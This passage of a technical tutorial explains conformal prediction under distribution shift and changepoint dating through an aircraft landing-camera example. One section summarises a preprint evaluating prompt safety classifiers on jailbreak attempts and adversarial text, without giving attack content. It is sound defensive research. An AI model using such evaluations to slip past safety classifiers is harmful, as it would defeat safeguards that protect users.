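The correction r_t is the probability that, if nothing ever changed, the monitor would raise no alarm before landing t. It is necessary because the guarantee covers only cases in which the alarm came after the change. By Ville's inequality, a run from the true date T wrongly rejects it with probability at most α·r_T. Before the changepoint the data look exactly as they would without any change, so the probability of reaching T without an alarm is r_T. Dividing α·r_T by r_T gives an error rate of at most α among cases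 with no alarm before the change. To reject a date at the 5% level, the wealth must exceed 20 when r_t is 1 and 40 when r_t is 0.5.

Engineers can estimate r_t without knowing how landing errors are distributed. If a monitor ranks each landing against all earlier ones, the probability of a false alarm by any given landing is the same for every error distribution. Engineers can therefore run the monitor many times on random numbers and count how often it reaches landing t without an alarm. If the monitor has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, they can use 0.99 for r_t.

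An earlier version of the method, in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (Saha and Ramdas, 2025), required two known, non-overlapping classes of distributions, one for the data before the change and one for the data after it. That suits a factory process with a well-understood failure, but nobody can list in advance every pattern of errors that a damaged camera might produce. Hore and Ramdas (2026) also avoid such classes in *Conformal changepoint localization*. They test each candidate date by separately shuffling the data before and after it. Their guarantee applies to a sample whose size is fixed in advance, such as a completed production batch, but not to a sequence that ends when an alarm sounds.

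#### How precise the dates are

Saha and Ramdas first tested the 2026 method on simulated numbers with a standard deviation of 1, whose average jumped from −1 to 1 at the 500th observation. The alarm came about 40 observations after the change. Over 100 runs, the 90% confidence set contained the true date of the change 93% of the time and held about 11 dates on average. When they halved the jump, the average delay rose to 67 observations and the set grew to 26 dates.

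A later alarm can make the date of the change more precise, since it leaves more data from after the change. With an alarm threshold of 10,000, the average delay was 36 observations and the set held 21 dates. Raising the threshold to 50,000 increased the average delay to 43 and reduced the set to 9 dates on average. This comparison overstates the improvement a little, because the average of 9 leaves out runs with delays under about 37 observations. For the aircraft, a more precise date would not justify seven more landings under a false guarantee.

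The method also works on images, given a suitable score. In a sequence of handwritten digits that switched from threes to sevens at the 400th image, the 90% set ran from 395 to 400. In a harder version, the share of sevens rose from 20% to 80% at the same point, and the set ran from 396 to 407. Both tests used a neural network already trained to distinguish the two digits. The guarantee also holds for a worse score, but the set would be wider.

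The last experiment returned to the wine data, with 399 white wines followed by red ones. A winery that had bottled red wine by mistake would want to know which earlier bottles it could still sell as white. The lower confidence set started at 387, so the winery could treat the first 386 bottles as white with 90% confidence, though this would leave out 13 bottles that were also white. But the set also included nearly every later date up to 499. A team can use the forward runs to certify old data but needs the backward runs to certify new data.

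#### When the dates can mislead

All of these probabilities assume that the alarm followed a real change. If the monitor has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the 90% set still has unconditional coverage of at least 0.90 × 0.99, or 89.1%. CUSUM normally guarantees only a minimum average time to a false alarm. For such monitors, Saha and Ramdas (2025) prove that no set of dates up to the alarm can have unconditional coverage at a fixed level. This is because a false alarm almost certainly comes first if the real change is far enough in the future, and the set then cannot include the date of the change.

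The time to a false alarm can also vary widely around its average. *Retrain or not retrain* reports simulations, without any change in the data, of a statistic related to CUSUM with a target average of one million observations between false alarms. A quarter of the runs raised a false alarm before about 320,000 observations. A range of dates from the method therefore does not confirm that a change happened, because the procedure assumes there was one and then estimates its date.

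The landings on each side of the change must also be exchangeable, and data from a control system often are not. The controller's reaction to one landing can affect the next, and the airline may change its rules after a run of bad landings. Even daily morning mist can make the order informative. *Retrain or not retrain* suggests feeding new cases to the monitor in randomly shuffled batches, which removes patterns within a batch. Shuffling also removes the true order within each batch, so the engineers could date a change only to the nearest batch.

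The backward and forward runs depend on different parts of this assumption. The backward run can certify that landings are new as long as the landings before the change are exchangeable, so it remains valid if a lens starts to cloud at landing 301 and keeps getting worse. The landings from 301 on would all be new, but their distribution would keep changing, so a threshold computed from the first of them would soon be out of date.

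### Why the landings that triggered the alarm are a poor calibration set

Suppose the lower confidence set for the knocked camera starts at landing 294 and the upper set ends at landing 312. The engineers can then sort the landings as follows, again assuming the alarm was genuine.

| Landings | What the engineers know | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| 1–293 | Before the change, with 95% confidence | None for the new alignment; reweighting, if only the inputs had changed |
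| 294–311 | Could be either | Leave out |
| 312–340 | After the change, with 95% confidence, but part of the evidence for the alarm | Looking for the cause |
| 341 onward | After the alarm | Setting a new threshold |

Landings 312 to 340 are a selected sample, which makes them a problem for calibration even though they are already available and very probably reflect the new alignment. The alarm sounded after landing 340 because the errors up to that point were extreme enough to push the monitor over its limit. With milder errors, the monitor would have continued and the sample would have ended later. Saha and Ramdas note that the data on each side of the change are no longer exchangeable once one conditions on the time of the alarm. Their correction repairs the confidence set for the date of the change, but it does not correct a threshold computed from the same landings.

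A simplified monitor shows how large the bias can be. Suppose that 20% of landings after the change are misses and that the monitor raises the alarm at the first one. One time in five, the first landing is a miss, so the sample is a single landing with a miss rate of 100%. Longer samples also contain only one miss, so their miss rates are lower. On average, the miss rate in the sample is 40%, twice the true rate. A real monitor needs more evidence than one miss, so its bias will usually be smaller, but it arises in the same way. With the λ = 0.8 bet from the earlier example, the wealth grows only when an error ranks in the worse half, so the landing that triggers the alarm always comes from that half.

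The small sample makes the problem worse. With 29 landings and a 5% target miss rate, the conformal rule selects the error at rank ⌈30 × 0.95⌉ = 29, which is the largest. The new threshold would depend on a single landing, quite possibly one of those that set off the alarm. If that error was 1.4 m, the airline might conclude that the camera is unusable when the true 95% level is 0.9 m.

The bias can also make the threshold too low, which is the more dangerous mistake. Some monitors learn from the data whether to bet on large or small errors. One that has come to bet on small errors will stop after a run of unusually good landings, and the threshold would then be based on those landings. The starting point of the sample is also biased, because the engineers chose landing 312 by looking at the same errors.

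These landings are still useful for finding the cause. If nearly all of the errors point to the left, the camera mount is a likely cause. The engineers should confirm this by measuring the mount or checking later landings, since the pattern came from a selected sample.

Landings from 341 onward do not have this problem, because whether the alarm sounds after landing 340 depends only on the landings up to that point. If landings with the new alignment are independent draws from one distribution, those after the alarm are an ordinary sample from it. The engineers still have to allow for how the fallback mode affects the data.

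Using later landings also protects against a false alarm. If the mount never moved and the monitor reacted to a chance run of large errors, landings 312 to 340 would still contain that run, and a threshold based on them would seem to confirm the alarm. From landing 341 onward, the errors would return to their usual level.

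## Reweighting the old calibration data

Landings after the alarm are the cleanest basis for a new threshold, but there are none when the alarm sounds. If the engineers conclude that only the mix of conditions has changed, they can compute a threshold immediately from the 1,000 old errors by counting some more heavily than others.

Suppose 900 of the old landings took place by day and 100 by night, and a new timetable puts half of all landings at night. A night image still implies the same position as before, so the 100 old night errors still show how the camera performs in the dark, but they make up too small a share of the calibration set.

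### How the weights work

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) introduced *weighted conformal prediction* for this situation. As in the fog example for WATCH, each old score is weighted by the *density ratio* of its input, the probability of that input now divided by its probability before. A night landing gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and a day landing gets 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.556.

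| | Day | Night | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old landings | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of landings before | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Share of landings now | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Weight of each old landing | 0.556 | 5 | |
| Combined weight | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Old errors above 0.8 m (invented split) | 29 | 20 | 49 |
| Combined weight of those errors | 16 | 100 | 116 |

The errors above 0.8 m now carry 11.6% of the weight, so keeping the old threshold would more than double the 5% miss rate. The engineers compute a new threshold for each landing as follows:

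1. Find the weights of the 1,000 old landings and of the new landing, w(x), from their inputs.
2. Divide each weight by the total of all 1,001, so that the shares add up to one. The new landing's share is w(x) / (Σw(xⱼ) + w(x)), where the sum runs over the old landings.
3. Place the new landing's share at infinity, because nobody knows its error yet.
4. Take the smallest old error for which the old errors up to and including it carry a share of at least 1 − α.

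The new landing's own weight makes the threshold slightly higher at night. For a new night landing, the total weight is 1,005, and the old errors above the threshold can have a combined weight of at most 45.2. For a day landing, the maximum is 49.5. Suppose that nine night errors and five day errors exceed 0.95 m, with a combined weight of 47.8. This weight is acceptable for a day landing but not for a night landing. If the next error above 0.95 m is 0.97 m, and both came from night landings, the threshold is 0.95 m by day and 0.97 m at night, both within the controller's 1.0 m limit.

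A case with only two landings shows why these are the right weights. One landing is old and the other new, and one was by day and the other by night, but we don't know which was which. The probability that the old landing was by day and the new one by night is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The probability of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The night landing is therefore nine times as likely as the day landing to be the new one, which matches the ratio of their weights, 5 to 0.556.

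The same holds for 1,001 landings. If someone shuffles them and removes the dates, the probability that any given landing is the new one equals its share of the total weight. Tibshirani and colleagues call this property *weighted exchangeability*. It means that the new error falls within the weighted 95% level with probability at least 95%. Placing the new landing's share at infinity doesn't affect this, because raising an error that is already above the threshold doesn't change the threshold.

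Coverage returns to at least 1 − α under four conditions:

- The old cases are independent draws from one distribution, and the new case is an independent draw from the new distribution.
- The relation between input and outcome is the same in both.
- Every kind of input that can occur now could also occur before.
- The engineers know the density ratio, at least up to a constant factor, which cancels in step 2.

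The restored guarantee holds on average over the new mix of landings. In the example, eight of the 100 old night errors exceed the night threshold and five of the 900 day errors exceed the day threshold, so the miss rate is probably about 8% at night and below 1% by day. An operator who wants 95% coverage at night can use the night landings alone and take the 96th smallest of their 100 errors as the threshold. This threshold needs no weights and remains valid if the timetable changes again, but it is higher and might exceed 1.0 m. Weights are more useful when conditions vary continuously, as visibility does, instead of falling into a few groups.

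### Fewer effective landings

Weighting makes the threshold depend heavily on a minority of the old landings. A common rule of thumb for the resulting loss of information is the *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the aircraft, it is

1,000² / (900 × 0.556² + 100 × 5²) = 360.

The weighted threshold is therefore about as stable as an unweighted one from 360 landings. The true miss rate typically differs from 5% by about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 landings and about 1.1 points with 360. If all landings moved to night, the effective sample size would fall to 100, because the day landings would have zero weight.

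Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They predicted the sound level from five variables, aimed for 90% coverage, and repeated the experiment with 5,000 random splits of the data. Without a shift, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of test cases on average. When they changed the distribution of two variables, its coverage fell to 82.2%, and using the true weights raised coverage to 90.8%. The weighted method's coverage varied more from split to split than ordinary coverage had without a shift. Unweighted coverage varied by almost the same amount when they used only the effective number of calibration cases, so the smaller effective sample explained the extra variation. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) also attributes this loss of reliability to weighting.

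The formula does not account for the errors themselves, so it can overstate how stable the threshold is. In the landing example, most of the large errors occurred at night, so the threshold depends mainly on 100 landings and is less stable than a sample size of 360 suggests.

### When the threshold becomes infinite

If the new case has a share of the total weight greater than α, the old cases together carry less than 1 − α, and the threshold is infinite. This happens when

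w(x) > α/(1 − α) × Σw(xⱼ).

For the aircraft, the limit is 0.05/0.95 × 1,000, or about 53. A night landing's weight of 5 is far below it. But if snow made up 0.1% of landings before and 6% now, each snow landing has a weight of 60, which is over the limit, so the camera has no usable error bound in snow.

Snow also affects the bound in good weather. If the calibration set contains one snow landing, that landing carries about 6% of the weight, so the threshold for every landing must be at least as large as the snow landing's error. If snow was impossible before the change, for example because the airline served only tropical airports, the density ratio for snow landings is infinite and weighting gives no finite bound for them.

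### Estimating the weights

An airline can read the share of night landings from its timetable. It has no such source for the distribution of haze or glare, so the engineers have to estimate the density ratio by comparing old and new images. They don't need the true positions for this.

The usual way to estimate the weights is to train a classifier, as WATCH does, to tell new inputs from old ones. If the classifier gives an image a probability p of being new, the image's estimated weight is p/(1 − p). These odds equal the density ratio times a constant that depends on the numbers of old and new images, and the constant cancels. In the wing experiment, weights from two kinds of classifier each gave an average coverage of 91.0%. That test was easy because there were only five variables and one classifier used a model that exactly matched the shift. The other classifier sometimes assigned a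 probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

Errors in the weights reduce coverage. Suppose the engineers assume that 40% of landings will be at night and the true share is 50%. The two mixes differ by 0.10 in total variation, so coverage can fall at most 10 points below the 95% target. The actual loss is usually smaller. If the miss rate is 11.6% at night and 0.6% by day, the average is 5% under the assumed mix and 6.1% under the true one. If the engineers are sure the camera is worse at night, they can guard against this loss by assuming the largest plausible night share.

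#### A second chance to be right

*Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (Lei and Candès, 2020) gives a method that can tolerate poor weights. The method is meant to predict how individual patients would respond to a treatment when the patients who received it differ from the rest of the population. Its scores measure how far an outcome falls outside a range that a second model predicts for that patient.

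For the aircraft, the second model would predict from each image an error level that only 5% of similar landings exceed. The score would be the actual error minus this level. If the second model is accurate, 5% of the scores are above zero for every kind of image, so the weighted threshold is close to zero whatever the weights, and the error bound is close to the predicted level. If the second model is wrong but the weights are accurate, the ordinary weighted guarantee applies. Coverage is therefore approximately correct if either the model or the weights are accurate, which is called *double robustness*. The aircraft's current score is a plain distance, so it lacks this property.

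*Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2022) develops a method whose bias depends on the product of the two estimation errors, so two errors of 10% leave a bias of roughly 1%. Its coverage guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. The paper proves that, unless either the covariate shift or the relation between input and outcome is fully known in advance, any method with guaranteed coverage at a finite sample size will, with high probability, return sets of infinite size.

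#### High-confidence versions

Weighted conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over calibration sets. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) studies how far coverage can vary between sets, but it assumes that the density ratio is known. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives a method that also allows for estimated weights.

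When the weights are known, the method uses *rejection sampling*. It keeps each old case with probability w/b, where b is the largest possible weight. For the aircraft b is 5, so it keeps all 100 night landings and each day landing with probability 0.111, which leaves about 100 of each. These 200 or so landings are an ordinary independent sample from the new mix, so the engineers can apply the usual high-confidence rule. With δ at 10% and exactly 200 landings, the rule selects the 195th smallest error. 2.5% of the retained landings exceed this threshold, compared with 4% when the rule uses all 1,000 landings without a shift.

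When the weights are uncertain, Park and colleagues sort cases into bins and compute a confidence interval for the weight in each bin. If 100 of 200 new landings are at night, the 95% interval for the night share runs from about 43% to 57%. If the old share was exactly 10%, the night weight then lies between 4.3 and 5.7. For each candidate threshold, the algorithm assumes the worst case by giving the highest plausible weight to every old landing that exceeds the threshold and the lowest to every other old landing. The resulting threshold meets the target miss rate with probability at least 1 − δ_C − δ_w, where δ_C allows for an unrepresentative calibration sample and δ_w for intervals that do not contain the true weights.

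This finite-sample guarantee is consistent with the result of Yang and colleagues because it additionally assumes that the input distributions vary smoothly. Park and colleagues set the degree of smoothness by hand and leave estimating it rigorously to future work. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) extends their approach with a correction for the estimated ratio, but it aims for a high-confidence guarantee that holds only asymptotically.

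Park and colleagues tested their method on images from 345 classes in six styles. They calibrated on 50,000 images from all six styles and tested on one style at a time. The limit on the miss rate was 10%. For sketches, the average miss rate over 100 trials was 14.2% without weights, 11.6% with ordinary weighted conformal prediction and 7.8% with their method. The prediction sets contained an average of 13, 19 and 40 labels, respectively.

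With ordinary weighting, the miss rate exceeded 10% in four of the six styles. The 10% limit applies to the average miss rate, and these figures are averages over many trials, so errors in the estimated weights are the most likely explanation. The hardest style was infographics, where the model's top prediction was wrong 71% of the time. The new method kept the miss rate there at 7.8%, which meets the guarantee, but its sets contained an average of 216 of the 345 labels, too many to be of much use.

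### Weights for label shift

The same method works for label shift if the weights come from the outcomes. Podkopaev and Ramdas developed this version in 2021. Suppose 20% of old landings were left of the centre line and 60% are now. Old landings on the left get a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and the others get 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Since nobody knows in advance which side the new landing will be on, the procedure tries each possible side with its weight and keeps every position that passes.

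The engineers also have to estimate the new 60% share without knowing the true positions. Suppose that in the old data the camera reported "left" for 90% of approaches from the left and 10% of the others. If it now reports "left" for 58% of landings, the true share p satisfies 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.58, so p is 60%. This works only if approaches from each side still produce the same kinds of image as before. A knocked camera mount would change the 90% and 10% rates and make the estimate wrong.

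A small number of possible outcomes leaves only a few weights to estimate. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) uses this to simplify Park and colleagues' high-confidence method.

### When the density ratio collapses

Classifiers that estimate weights can fail on high-dimensional data such as images and text. With thousands of numbers for each case and only a few hundred cases, a classifier can often separate old from new perfectly, even if the differences it finds are unrelated to prediction errors. It then gives every old case almost no chance of being new, so all their weights are close to zero.

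*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, a preprint by Jun Wen Leong, documents this failure in programs that classify prompts to a language model as harmful or harmless. Leong tested four programs, two small and two based on large language models, with a target coverage of 90%. The calibration set had 300 harmless prompts, and the new data were 200 harmful ones: known attempts to bypass safety rules, paraphrased harmful requests, and requests with added text designed to fool one of the programs.

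The weights came from a classifier trained on each program's *embeddings*, the lists of 768 to 4,096 numbers that represent a prompt internally. Leong limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10. For three of the four programs, every calibration prompt got the minimum weight of 0.1, whatever the type of new data. Equal weights have the same effect as no weights, so the adaptation step ran normally but did almost nothing.

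Coverage still rose by up to 10 points in these cases, at least partly because Leong's implementation gave every new prompt a fixed weight of 1, ten times the weight of an old one. This moved the threshold from the 90.3% level of the old scores to the 93.0% level without using any information about the new data. The fourth program avoided a complete collapse, and weighting raised its coverage of paraphrased requests from 39.5% to 78.5%.

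Leong then compressed the embeddings to 32 numbers with *principal component analysis*, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. On the known attempts to bypass safety rules, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for one of the large programs and from 69.0% to 89.5% for the other. The second gain overstates the benefit of compression, because the 69.0% starting figure matches coverage without weights, and the collapsed weights had already reached 76.5%. With 64 numbers, the weights collapsed again for one program, and with 128 they collapsed for both. Leong did not measure the effect of compression for the other types of new data.

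These results are good evidence that the collapse happens and weaker evidence that compression repairs it. Leong describes the recovery of coverage as empirical, with no theorem to support it. The change from harmless to harmful prompts was also not a pure covariate shift. Leong did not measure the size of the prediction sets either, and with two possible labels, a program can raise its coverage by returning both more often.

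#### How to recognise a collapse

The effective sample size can be misleading here. A value close to the full sample size normally means that the old and new inputs are alike, but in Leong's collapsed cases it was about 300 out of 300 because all the weights were equally small. A nearly full effective sample size is therefore a warning sign if an input monitor has just raised an alarm.

Two more checks are whether many of the weights sit exactly at the lower limit and whether their average is far from 1. Correctly scaled density ratios average 1 over the old distribution, so an average near 0.1 means the estimate accounts for very little of the new data.

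The engineers should also test the classifier on images it did not train on. Leong randomly split old prompts into a pretend old set and a pretend new set, so there was no real difference between them. For one of the small programs, the classifier was right on 94% of its training examples but close to guessing on held-out prompts, because it had memorised individual prompts. If a classifier separates old from new almost perfectly on held-out images, the two groups may barely overlap, and the airline needs new landings.

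Weighting by a simple variable can avoid the problem. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that if only the distribution of one variable has changed, and the inputs at each value of that variable are distributed as before, the density ratio depends on that variable alone. The airline can then weight by day and night and ignore the thousands of pixels in each image. But these weights do not correct for a change within either group. If the new night landings are all at an airport with dim runway lights, the old night landings do not represent them.

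### Why weights cannot repair a concept shift

A weighted threshold is always either one of the old errors or infinity. If the largest old error is 1.4 m and a knocked camera mount now puts every estimate off by 2 m, no finite weighted threshold will cover any new landing.

The weights may not reveal a change in the relation between image and position. If the timetable and weather are unchanged and the new images look ordinary, the classifier can't separate old data from new. Every weight is then close to 1, the effective sample size is close to 1,000, and the threshold stays at 0.8 m. All the checks for a collapse pass even though the guarantee is false. The engineers therefore need separate evidence that the relation has not changed before they reweight.

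### Recalibrating without true outcomes

Some methods use unlabelled new data (inputs without their true outcomes) to adjust the scores or the threshold directly. Yilmaz and Heckel (2022) is an early example. A more recent one, *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026), considers changes in sensing conditions that don't affect the true label, such as a new lens that slightly blurs every picture. Weighting by inputs is not enough in general for these changes, because a slightly blurred image that used to indicate mist may now come from a clear day.

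They start with *pseudo-calibration*, which treats the model's predictions on new inputs as if they were the true labels and computes a threshold from the resulting scores. This would be useless for the aircraft's position estimate, because comparing the estimate with itself gives an error of zero on every landing. It makes more sense for a model that chooses between labels and scores each one. But the predicted label always has the best score, so the threshold tends to be too strict and coverage too low.

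Siahkali and colleagues prove that coverage is at least

1 − α − L − Kρ.

L is the average penalty on the old data for predictions that are wrong or only narrowly right. K limits how fast the model's preference between labels can change as the input changes, and ρ limits how far the inputs for each label have moved. If the target is 80%, L is 0.10 and Kρ is 0.05, the guarantee is 65%. The proof assumes each label is as common as before. It also needs a value for ρ, which must come from physical knowledge of the sensor because unlabelled data do not reveal it.

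To raise coverage, their improved method replaces the model's label with a random one when the model's confidence is below a cutoff. They set this cutoff using labelled old data. Random labels tend to have worse scores, which loosens the threshold. The table gives some of their results on handwritten digits and small photographs with added noise and altered appearance. The target coverage was 80%, and each figure is an average of five runs.

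| New data | Old threshold | Model's own labels | Some random labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, mild change | 72% | 78% | 90% | 80% |
| Digits, severe change | 24% | 33% | 53% | 80% |
| Photographs in 10 classes, moderate change | 52% | 49% | 91% | 80% |
| Photographs in 100 classes, mild change | 75% | 42% | 93% | 80% |

Random labels helped in every row, but coverage was well above the target in three rows and far below it in the fourth. For the photographs in 10 classes, the method returned an average of 3.8 labels, compared with 2.3 for a threshold set with true labels. Using only the model's own labels was sometimes worse than keeping the old threshold. An operator without true labels can't tell which row describes her situation, so these methods are better suited to making a temporary adjustment than to restoring a guarantee.

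Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) show in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that some of this uncertainty is unavoidable. They require the target coverage within each class separately and allow *joint shift*, where the inputs and their relation to the labels change together. Under these conditions, no method can always find efficient thresholds, even with complete knowledge of the old distribution and unlimited unlabelled new inputs.

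Their proof constructs two situations that look identical without labels. Suppose a model classifies runways as clear or obstructed, and many new images are hazy. In one situation, every hazy runway is clear. In the other, the images are the same, but most obstructed runways are in haze, where the model assigns obstruction a very low probability. A method that covers 95% of obstructed runways in both situations has to include "obstructed" as a possibility for most hazy images. In the first situation, all of these warnings are unnecessary, but we could never learn that by collecting more unlabeled images.

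The result applies only to prediction sets small enough to be useful, since a method can always achieve coverage by returning every label. It does not rule out guarantees under covariate shift, label shift or a known limit on the change, because each of these assumptions excludes some of the situations that unlabelled data cannot distinguish. Han and colleagues then calculate how many labelled cases are enough without such an assumption.

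## Collecting fresh calibration data and how long it takes

True positions for the new landings remove the ambiguity that images alone leave. With them, the engineers can apply split conformal prediction using only the new landings, without weights and without knowing what kind of change occurred. They start at landing 341, after the alarm, because the errors that set it off are a selected sample. There still have to be enough new landings, and they have to resemble future ones.

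### How many landings a threshold needs

The conformal rule takes the score at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The threshold is finite only if this rank is no larger than n, which requires

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

An average guarantee needs at least 19 new landings for a 5% target miss rate, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With exactly that many, the threshold is the largest of their errors.

With only 19 landings, the true miss rate of a particular threshold may be far from the 5% average. Replacing each error with its percentile among all errors that could occur in the new conditions shows how far. If the landings are independent and no two errors tie, these percentiles behave like uniform draws between 0 and 1, however the errors are distributed. The coverage of the threshold at rank k is the kth smallest of the n percentiles, so it follows a *Beta distribution* with parameters k and n + 1 − k, whose average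 is k/(n + 1).

For the largest of 19 errors, coverage is below 90% only if all 19 come from the lowest 90% of the distribution, which has probability 0.9¹⁹, or about 13.5%. More than one operator in eight would therefore have a true miss rate above 10%, twice the target. The chance of a miss rate above 5% is 38%, and the chance of one above 20% is 1.4%.

With a stricter target of 1% and the minimum 99 landings, the chance that the true miss rate is more than double the target is still about 13.5%. Collecting more landings than the minimum reduces this risk. With 199 landings and a 5% target, the chance of a true miss rate above 10% is below 1%.

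A high-confidence guarantee limits this risk directly. If the threshold is the largest of n errors, its true miss rate exceeds α with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. Keeping this probability to at most δ requires

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

With δ at 5%, the minimum is 59 landings for a 5% target, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, roughly three times as many as for the average guarantee.

### From landings to days

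Suppose pilots land the affected aircraft 40 times a day while the camera runs in the background. The monitor can use an immediate reading from the ground system, but the engineers calibrate only with positions that surveyors have checked, which are available two days after each landing. Collecting calibration data from n landings therefore takes n/40 + 2 days.

| Target miss rate | Average guarantee | High-confidence guarantee (δ = 5%) |
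|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 landings, 2.5 days | 59 landings, 3.5 days |
| 1% | 99 landings, 4.5 days | 299 landings, 9.5 days |
| 0.1% | 999 landings, 27 days | 2,995 landings, 77 days |

These times do not include finding the cause or repairing the camera. If the engineers retrain the model on some of the new landings, they need separate landings for calibration.

The minimum sample gives a finite threshold, but it may be too high to use. Suppose 2% of errors in the new conditions exceed the controller's 1.0 m limit, which is well within the 5% target. With 59 landings, the threshold is the largest error, and the chance that all 59 errors are at most 1.0 m is only 0.98⁵⁹, or about 30%. There is therefore about a 70% chance that the airline would collect the data and still be unable to use the camera.

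With a larger sample, the engineers can ignore a few of the largest errors and keep the same guarantee. The table shows how this affects the chance of getting a usable threshold when the target and δ are both 5%.

| Landings | Errors that may exceed the threshold | Chance that the threshold is at most 1.0 m | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% | 3.5 days |
| 93 | 1 | 44% | 4.3 days |
| 181 | 4 | 70% | 6.5 days |
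| 311 | 9 | 90% | 9.8 days |

An airline planning for this change should therefore expect a suspension closer to ten days than to three and a half. The engineers must also choose the sample size in advance, so they can't start with 59 landings and keep adding more until the threshold is low enough.

### What shortens the suspension

The best way to save time depends on the target. At 5%, waiting for the surveyors takes two of the 3.5 days, so checking positions in one day would save more time than doubling the number of landings per day. At 0.1%, collecting the landings takes 75 of the 77 days, so doubling the number per day would save more than a month.

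Test flights provide extra landings and are the only source of data if the fleet is grounded. But crews tend to fly them in good weather, often repeatedly on the same runway. A threshold calibrated on such flights applies only to those conditions. The airline can reduce this bias by drawing the airport and time of each test at random from the coming timetable, and by not cancelling a test because of weather in which it would normally use the camera.

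Hiring more surveyors shortens the wait without changing which landings enter the sample, as long as they check every landing. If they choose which landings to check, their choices bias the sample. Surveyors who investigate landings that looked bad will make the camera appear worse than it is, and those who skip foggy airports will probably make it appear better. A ground system that often fails in fog has the same effect as skipping those airports.

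Pooling data across a fleet helps most when the target is strict, but only if the same change affected every aircraft. If a mechanic knocked the camera mount on one aircraft, landings by the others provide no information about its new alignment. Pooling is more suitable after a software update to the whole fleet. Even then, the guarantee is an average over the fleet. If 19 aircraft miss on 2% of landings and one with a loose mount misses on 60%, the fleet's miss rate is 4.9%, which meets the 5% target. The airline should therefore compare the errors of individual aircraft before it relies on the pooled threshold.

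#### Data from the fallback mode

Most of the new landings will come from the fallback mode, which may not represent normal operation. Suppose the airline lands only in clear weather during the suspension, but 20% of its landings are normally in fog. A threshold that covers 95% of clear landings guarantees only 0.8 × 95%, or 76%, over all landings, because every foggy landing could be a miss. If fog normally accounts for 2% of landings, covering 97% of clear landings is enough for 95% overall, as with the enlarged threshold for ρ = 0.02. With a larger share, the airline needs data from foggy landings or a rule against using the camera in fog.

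Data from landings flown by pilots has a less obvious bias. When the camera controls the aircraft, an error in its position estimate moves the aircraft, which changes the next image and possibly the next error. When a pilot flies and the camera only records, its errors don't affect the flight path, so the background scores can't show how errors build up. The airline can check whether errors are larger under camera control by flying test landings that way, in good conditions and with a pilot ready to take over. It should fly enough of them to set the final threshold from those landings alone, in case their errors do turn out to be larger.

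### Checking the data as they arrive

The high-confidence guarantee breaks if engineers, under pressure to resume, recompute the threshold every day and stop collecting when it falls below 1.0 m. Suppose slightly more than 5% of errors exceed 1.0 m, so the engineers should not accept that threshold. The chance that they wrongly accept it after 59 landings is 4.8%. Adding a second check at 93 landings raises the chance to 7.5%, and a third at 124 raises it to 9.3%.

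Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, prove that under mild conditions, someone who keeps adding data and applies a fixed-size correction each time is certain to exceed the target miss rate infinitely often. They also give a correction that holds at all sample sizes simultaneously. The engineers choose the lowest threshold whose miss rate on the new landings is at most α − γₙ, where γₙ is a safety margin that shrinks as the sample size n grows. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold in the sequence then has a true miss rate of at most α.

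The margin shrinks in proportion to √(log log n / n), which is barely slower than the usual 1/√n. Hultberg and colleagues also prove that no margin that shrinks faster can work. The main drawback is the wait for the first finite threshold. With δ at 5%, their formula gives one after 138 landings for a 5% target, 718 for 1% and 7,237 for 0.1%. At 40 landings a day, these take 5.5, 20 and 183 days.

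#### Betting until the threshold is safe

An alternative is to continue labelling until a bet that the camera is safe has clearly paid off, using the method of Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*. It uses the same mathematics as the monitor that raised the alarm, but with the opposite purpose. For each candidate threshold, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that the miss rate is below α. After each landing, the wealth changes by the factor

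1 + λ(α − miss),

where miss is 1 if the error exceeds the candidate threshold and 0 otherwise. The size of the bet, λ, can be at most 1/(1 − α), and the gambler must choose it before seeing the landing. If the true miss rate is α or higher, the gambler can't expect to profit. By Ville's inequality, the wealth then has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ. The engineers accept a candidate once its gambler, and those for all higher thresholds, have reached 1/δ.

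The airline mainly wants to know whether 1.0 m is safe. With α and δ both at 5%, the gambler needs a wealth of 20. The largest permitted bet multiplies the wealth by 1.053 after each covered landing, so 59 landings without a miss are enough to reach 20, the same number as with a fixed sample. But a single miss permanently reduces the wealth to zero.

A more cautious gambler with λ = 0.5 needs 122 landings without a miss, and each miss adds about 26 covered landings to that number. If the true miss rate at 1.0 m is 2%, the wealth takes about 265 landings on average to reach 20, or 8.6 days including the wait for surveyors. This is comparable to the ten-day plan with 311 landings, and the engineers may stop earlier if there are few misses. The new guarantee is valid even if λ is chosen poorly, though it may take longer to obtain.

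#### Checking only some of the landings

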